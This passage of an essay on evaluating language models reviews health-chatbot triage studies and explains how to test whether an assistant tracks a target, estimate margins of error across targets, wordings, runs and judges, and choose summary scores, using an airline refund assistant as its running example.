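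The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), each time recommending that the person be seen within 24–48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the absence of a standard sign of emergency, such as active suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health similarly relied on the asthma patient speaking in full sentences.

The low miss rate came with frequent over-triage, and 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment for 47.6% of patients who needed care within 24–48 hours. Applying signal detection to the pooled results (H = 94.5%, F = 47.6%) gives a d′ of about 1.7 between these patients and true emergencies, with a strong bias towards escalation (c of about −0.8). A recommendation of immediate assessment only doubles the odds that the case is an emergency rather than one that could wait a day or two.

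Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the two measures. In further analysis, the chatbots appeared to order cases by urgency in similar ways and to differ mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Clinicians also found the middle levels hard. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 63.1% of ratings overall, and less often on intermediate cases than on routine care or emergencies.

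Free text did not cause more missed emergencies in this test. When the researchers removed the triage scale and asked for a one-sentence recommendation with timing, the chatbots identified 96.2% of emergencies. One possible reason is that the messages contained all the relevant facts and a single sentence left little room for a conditional plan.

The 5.5% isn't comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6% because the cases were different. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it used the ChatGPT Health vignettes to test OpenEvidence, a service for physicians. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of symptom-only emergencies and none of those with results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 47% and 56%, respectively.

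### When a member of the public writes the message

In all these tests, someone who knew the case decided what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) left that to members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and asked each participant to choose the right level of care and name the conditions behind that choice. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

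| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. Participants then often left the relevant condition out of their final answers.

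Part of the first loss came from what people left out of their messages. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked important information. In seven of those 16, the participant described more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

This evidence complicates Fraile Navarro and colleagues' argument that single-message tests are unfair because real triage is a conversation. A conversation lets a model collect missing facts, but these conversations led to worse results than a complete written case. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the text didn't mention.

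Two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This is only one pair of messages, and without repeated runs, the difference in advice could be due to wording or chance.

When a language model replaced the participants, the simulated patients did better than real people both at naming a relevant condition (60.7% of the time) and at choosing the right level of care (57.3%). Their success at naming conditions in a scenario had no detectable relationship to how well people did in it. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated how much it helps the public, and couldn't have used the results to reliably find the scenarios where people struggled most.

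## How to test whether a model tracks a target

Simulated patients gave a misleading picture of how a health chatbot works with the public, and messages invented by an airline's staff could do the same for its refund assistant. A tester should therefore start from messages that passengers have actually sent, and then take these steps:

1. State the target and the range of prompts that the claim covers.
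2. List the shortcuts that could also produce correct answers.
3. Write rewordings, which keep the target the same, and contrast prompts, which change it, so that every shortcut gets some prompts wrong.
4. Have people label each prompt without seeing the intended answer.
5. Run each prompt in a new conversation, with the settings that real users will get.
6. Score the answers separately for each target.
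7. Report the counts, the margin of error, the shortcuts tested and the prompts that failed.

For the refund rule, the claim might be that the assistant refunds the right passengers when they say in one message, in English or Spanish, who cancelled. This claim doesn't cover passengers who lie, follow-up questions or messages that don't mention who cancelled.

The tester can find possible shortcuts by looking at other models' mistakes and checking which features of the draft prompts correlate with the correct answer. For example, passengers whose flight the airline cancelled usually complain about the airline, while those who changed their own plans usually don't. An assistant could therefore often be right by refunding anyone who blames the airline. The table shows what four shortcuts predict for prompts that end with "Can I get my money back?"

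| Prompt | Correct answer | Always say yes | Yes if it contains "cancelled" | Yes if the first word is "You" | Yes if it blames the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You cancelled my flight." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "I cancelled my flight." | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | no |
| "Your crew never turned up and the plane didn't leave." | yes | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
| "Your app kept crashing, so I gave up and cancelled my flight." | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** |

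Wrong answers are in bold. Only the last prompt gets a wrong answer from the assistant that pays whoever blames the airline. An assistant using a shortcut can still answer a prompt correctly by accident, so the tester needs several prompts for each shortcut, in both languages.

The failures may suggest shortcuts that nobody had listed. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's errors correlate with something other than the property under test, and holding some items back for later. The airline could write prompts to test for any newly suspected shortcut and add them to the held-back prompts for a second round.

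### Which wordings count

Two employees who handle refunds could label each prompt "pay", "refuse" or "unclear", and the tester could rewrite any prompt on which they disagree. This is best done before the assistant answers any prompts, because a tester who drops "unfair" prompts afterwards will tend to drop the ones the assistant failed. If a failure reveals a faulty prompt, the tester should remove that prompt for every model and report the removal.

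Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives similar advice for varying the wording of a grading instruction. The researcher fixes the grading rule first, varies only features that don't affect it, and has two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

Testers have no agreed set of wordings to sample from, and their choice can greatly change the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave models the MMLU exam with several versions of the instructions. Across four versions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the test software cut off many responses. Messing excluded it, but including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised wording's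 share of the variance to 70%.

The exclusion was reasonable, since that version changed the required form of the answer as well as the phrasing. But whether a tester should exclude a wording depends on who will use the model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, ran words together and put stray quotation marks around questions. They counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost, and 99.8% of the cases they checked met both conditions. An airline should include typing errors because passengers make them, but it has less reason to include stray quotation marks. If the airline has a log of real messages, it can take its test wordings from there. Otherwise, it has to publish its list of wordings and limit its claim to similar ones.

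### What published benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers often skip parts of this procedure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About a fifth of the papers didn't define what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness". Nearly half of the papers offered no evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

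The exact percentages depend somewhat on who read each paper. A second expert read 46 of the papers, and agreement between the readers was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, a figure as low as 16.0% means that readers of most of these papers couldn't tell whether a small difference between two models was more than chance.

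### Splitting the variation in scores

To calculate a margin of error, the tester needs to know how much scores vary from target to target, from wording to wording and from run to run. Cronbach and colleagues set out a method for this in 1972, called generalizability theory. The tester first uses a small pilot with several targets, wordings and runs to estimate the variance from each source, then uses those variances to predict the error of larger designs.

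The refund rule has only two targets, and the tester can simply report both. But suppose the airline wants to test its whole rulebook, which also covers lost bags, missed connections and so on, using n_t targets, n_w wordings written separately for each target, and n_r runs of each wording. Then

variance of the mean = V_target/n_t + V_wording/(n_t n_w) + V_run/(n_t n_w n_r).

V_target is the variance in success rates between targets, V_wording the variance between wordings of the same target, and V_run the variance between runs of the same wording. If these are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, the variance of a single answer is their sum, 0.12, about the same as for an assistant that is right 86% of the time (0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12). The table compares three ways to allocate 400 runs.

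| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, one wording each, four runs | (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.005) / 100 = 0.00105 | 0.032 |
| 100 targets, four wordings each, one run | (0.04 + 0.015 + 0.005) / 100 = 0.00060 | 0.024 |
| 400 targets, one wording each, one run | 0.12 / 400 = 0.00030 | 0.017 |

Testing new targets helps most, because each one also brings a new wording and a new run. Once the tester runs out of targets, new wordings help more than new runs. Messing tried this order on MMLU and found that, with larger budgets, adding wordings after the questions ran out roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording throughout.

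If the rulebook contains only those 100 targets, V_target drops out, because the targets aren't a sample from a larger set. The first two standard errors then become 0.025 and 0.014, so the extra wordings help even more. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions.

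The formula doesn't hold if every target shares a wording, such as one instruction placed before every message. If the success rate varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test with one instruction has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many targets it includes. Using four instructions reduces that minimum to 2.5 points. Messing showed this effect with judgments of which of two chatbot responses was better. With one judge model, one instruction and 2,000 comparisons, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

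The pilot also needs enough wordings. In Kishore's worked example with simulated data, four shared wordings gave an estimated variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

### How large the parts are in practice

Romanou and colleagues found that wording had a much larger effect than the 2.7% Messing found. In their tests, surface changes to a question explained about half of the variance in correctness for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

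The two results don't really conflict. Messing's figure is a share of the variance of an average over several wordings, while Romanou and colleagues' is a share of the variance of single answers. In the rulebook example, wording accounts for half of the variance of a single answer but only a quarter of the variance of an average over four wordings. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes chance differences between runs and is an upper limit on wording's share. Some of their changes were also harsher than paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 points when they damaged individual words, but only 0.4 when they paraphrased the question.

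Repeated runs usually do little to improve an estimate of how good one model is. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same coding problem, depending on the model. Even unlimited runs would therefore remove at most 41% of the variance for the least consistent model and 5% for the most consistent.

Repeated runs are more useful for deciding which of two models is better. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models question by question, so questions that were hard for both had little effect on the difference between them. The remaining noise was mostly randomness in the answers, which more runs can average out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the questions and averaging over runs reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 percentage points to between two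 and four. An airline choosing between two assistants should therefore give both the same prompts and run each prompt several times.

The airline should also ask how many tests a vendor ran. Messing cites a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above their true success rate. With a standard error of 0.032, the published rate would be about six percentage points too high.

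### Automated judges and cost

A tester can record whether the assistant starts a payment without using a judge. But the tone of an apology or the safety of medical advice has to be judged, so many testers have a language model score the responses. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences linked to the choice of judge made up 73% of the variance in the average score.

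*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a similar problem when models from different companies score the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

In Messing's safety test, using three judges and three versions of their instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Five versions and eight runs for each judge cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. The tester can use a pilot to find the point where extra spending stops helping.

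Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. Kishore simulated ratings in which the models, but not the human raters, gave higher scores to longer responses. The ratings were highly consistent from run to run, and the average over models and wordings agreed with human raters by all the usual standards. Only a direct comparison of the score differences with response length revealed the bias. A tester who suspects that judges reward something irrelevant has to check for it separately, using a sample that people have also scored.

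### Purpose, phrasing and model uncertainty

Generalizability theory as used so far splits the variation in correctness, and a model that answered everything correctly would have none. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, instead split the variation in the answers themselves, which ought to change when the user's purpose does. If v is the answer, I the purpose and p the prompt, then

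Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)].

The first term is the variation due to purpose, the second is the variation due to phrasing, and the third, called model uncertainty, is the variation that remains when the same prompt is run again. Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to 1. A model that tracks the purpose should have a large first share and a small second one.

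They wrote 15 everyday questions that call for a number, such as how long a supply of the drug prednisone will last. Each had three purposes (here, 1,000, 7,500 or 10,000 mg of the drug), 50 phrasings and 50 responses to each prompt, which makes 7,500 responses per question for each of five open models. Some of the results were:

| Question | Model | Purpose | Phrasing | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
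| How long the prednisone will last | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 9.3% | 59.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| How many trucks a number of boxes needs | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| How long a trip to Sydney takes from a given city | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 9.2% | 90.7% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

Model uncertainty was the largest share for every model when averaged over the questions, partly because they leave room for different assumptions, such as how bad the traffic is. The 70B model generally responded most to purpose, but its advantage over smaller models was often modest and didn't appear in every subject.

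A small purpose share can be appropriate. If all the cities are about equally far from Sydney, for example, the travel time should hardly change. A large share doesn't show that the answers are right, because the method measures only consistency, so an assistant that had the refund rule backwards would still get a purpose share of 100%.

GPT-4o-mini produced the phrasings by translating each question through two other languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning had survived. From 500 versions, Kunievsky and Evans kept the 50 that differed most from one another. This gives a wide range of phrasings, but it also favours versions whose meaning has drifted, which would inflate the phrasing share. But machine translation may also smooth out the oddities of real messages, which would make the share too small. A second set of prompts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote while playing a survey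 participant, gave broadly similar results for the two Llama models they tried. No human checked either set.

GPT-4o-mini also extracted the numbers from the responses, and it seems to have made some large mistakes. On a question about how many kilos a person would lose in a month on a certain diet, the published variance for Gemma 3 12B implies a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilos. GPT-4o-mini presumably sometimes extracted calories instead of kilos, so the 95% of variation assigned to "model uncertainty" on that question is probably mostly extraction error.

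### Checking that several tests measure one thing

A low margin of error doesn't show that a test measures what its name suggests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to check what tests measure by comparing scores across many models. If two tests both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Scores on the two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a history quiz.

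A latent factor model turns this idea into an equation. It assumes that each test score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test:

score = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + … + error.

Researchers know only the scores. They use software to find the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests, then look at which tests depend on the same ability.

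Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Much of the shared variation may therefore just reflect larger models doing better at everything, and the scores gave little support for treating the tasks as measures of separate abilities.

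Kearns then built a version in which size influences the hidden abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The largest factor's share fell to 41%. But the curve alone, without size, gave almost the same factors, so it seems to account for most of this change. When he used the new version to predict scores on a task he had left out, it beat an existing method on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

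This method needs scores from many models, so an airline can't use it to test a single assistant. The designer of a refund benchmark could use it to check whether scores on English, Spanish and contrast prompts correlate more strongly with each other than with general ability. But a shortcut that works on all the refund prompts would produce the same correlations as a shared ability, so the designer would still need prompts on which the shortcut fails.

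### Choosing a summary score

Suppose the airline tests three assistants on its rulebook, using 100 targets, each worded in the same four styles, one of which is Spanish. Each assistant answers all 400 prompts once and gets 20 wrong.

| Assistant | Where the mistakes are | Average | Worst style | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | all four wordings of five targets | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| F | one wording of 20 targets, spread evenly over the styles | 95% | 95% | 80% |
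| G | the Spanish wording of 20 targets | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The average is the right score for estimating how many cases the assistant will get wrong, as long as the test weights the wordings by how often passengers use them. Assistant G's 95% average is based on a quarter of passengers writing in Spanish. If only 5% do, it will get 99% of messages right.

Worst-case scoring suits an airline that has to serve Spanish speakers as well as everyone else, since the average can hide a failure that affects one group. It also matters when someone can choose the wording, such as a fraudster who rephrases a request until the assistant pays. In that case, the airline needs to check the worst-scoring wording of each target that calls for a refusal, not just the style that scores worst overall. Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that performance on the worst of several equivalent prompts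 is a lower limit on what a model can do.

The lowest of several noisy scores is also partly due to chance. With the variances from the rulebook example and four equally good styles, the lowest score would fall about three percentage points below the average by chance alone, so the tester should confirm a low score with new prompts.

All-correct scoring best matches the claim that a model tracks what the prompt stands for, because a correct answer to one wording can't make up for a wrong answer to another. Like pass^k, the score falls as the tester adds wordings or runs, so 80% on four wordings isn't comparable with 80% on ten. For rules with two possible answers, reporting d′ also helps, because an assistant can pay more of the passengers who are owed money simply by paying more passengers overall.

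None of these scores reflects how much harm a mistake does. If one of Assistant E's five failed targets is a passenger reporting chest pain during a flight, 95% is a terrible result, even though E has the best all-correct score of the three. The airline should list such targets in advance, report the results for each one separately, and decide what failure rate it can accept for each.

An ordinary test will probably be too small to reveal a rare failure. An assistant that mishandles one chest-pain message in 1,000 has a 67% chance of handling 400 randomly drawn ones correctly. The airline would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, according to the zero-failure bound. Testers who try to provoke the failure may find it much sooner, but the airline can't use their success rate to estimate how often it will happen to passengers.
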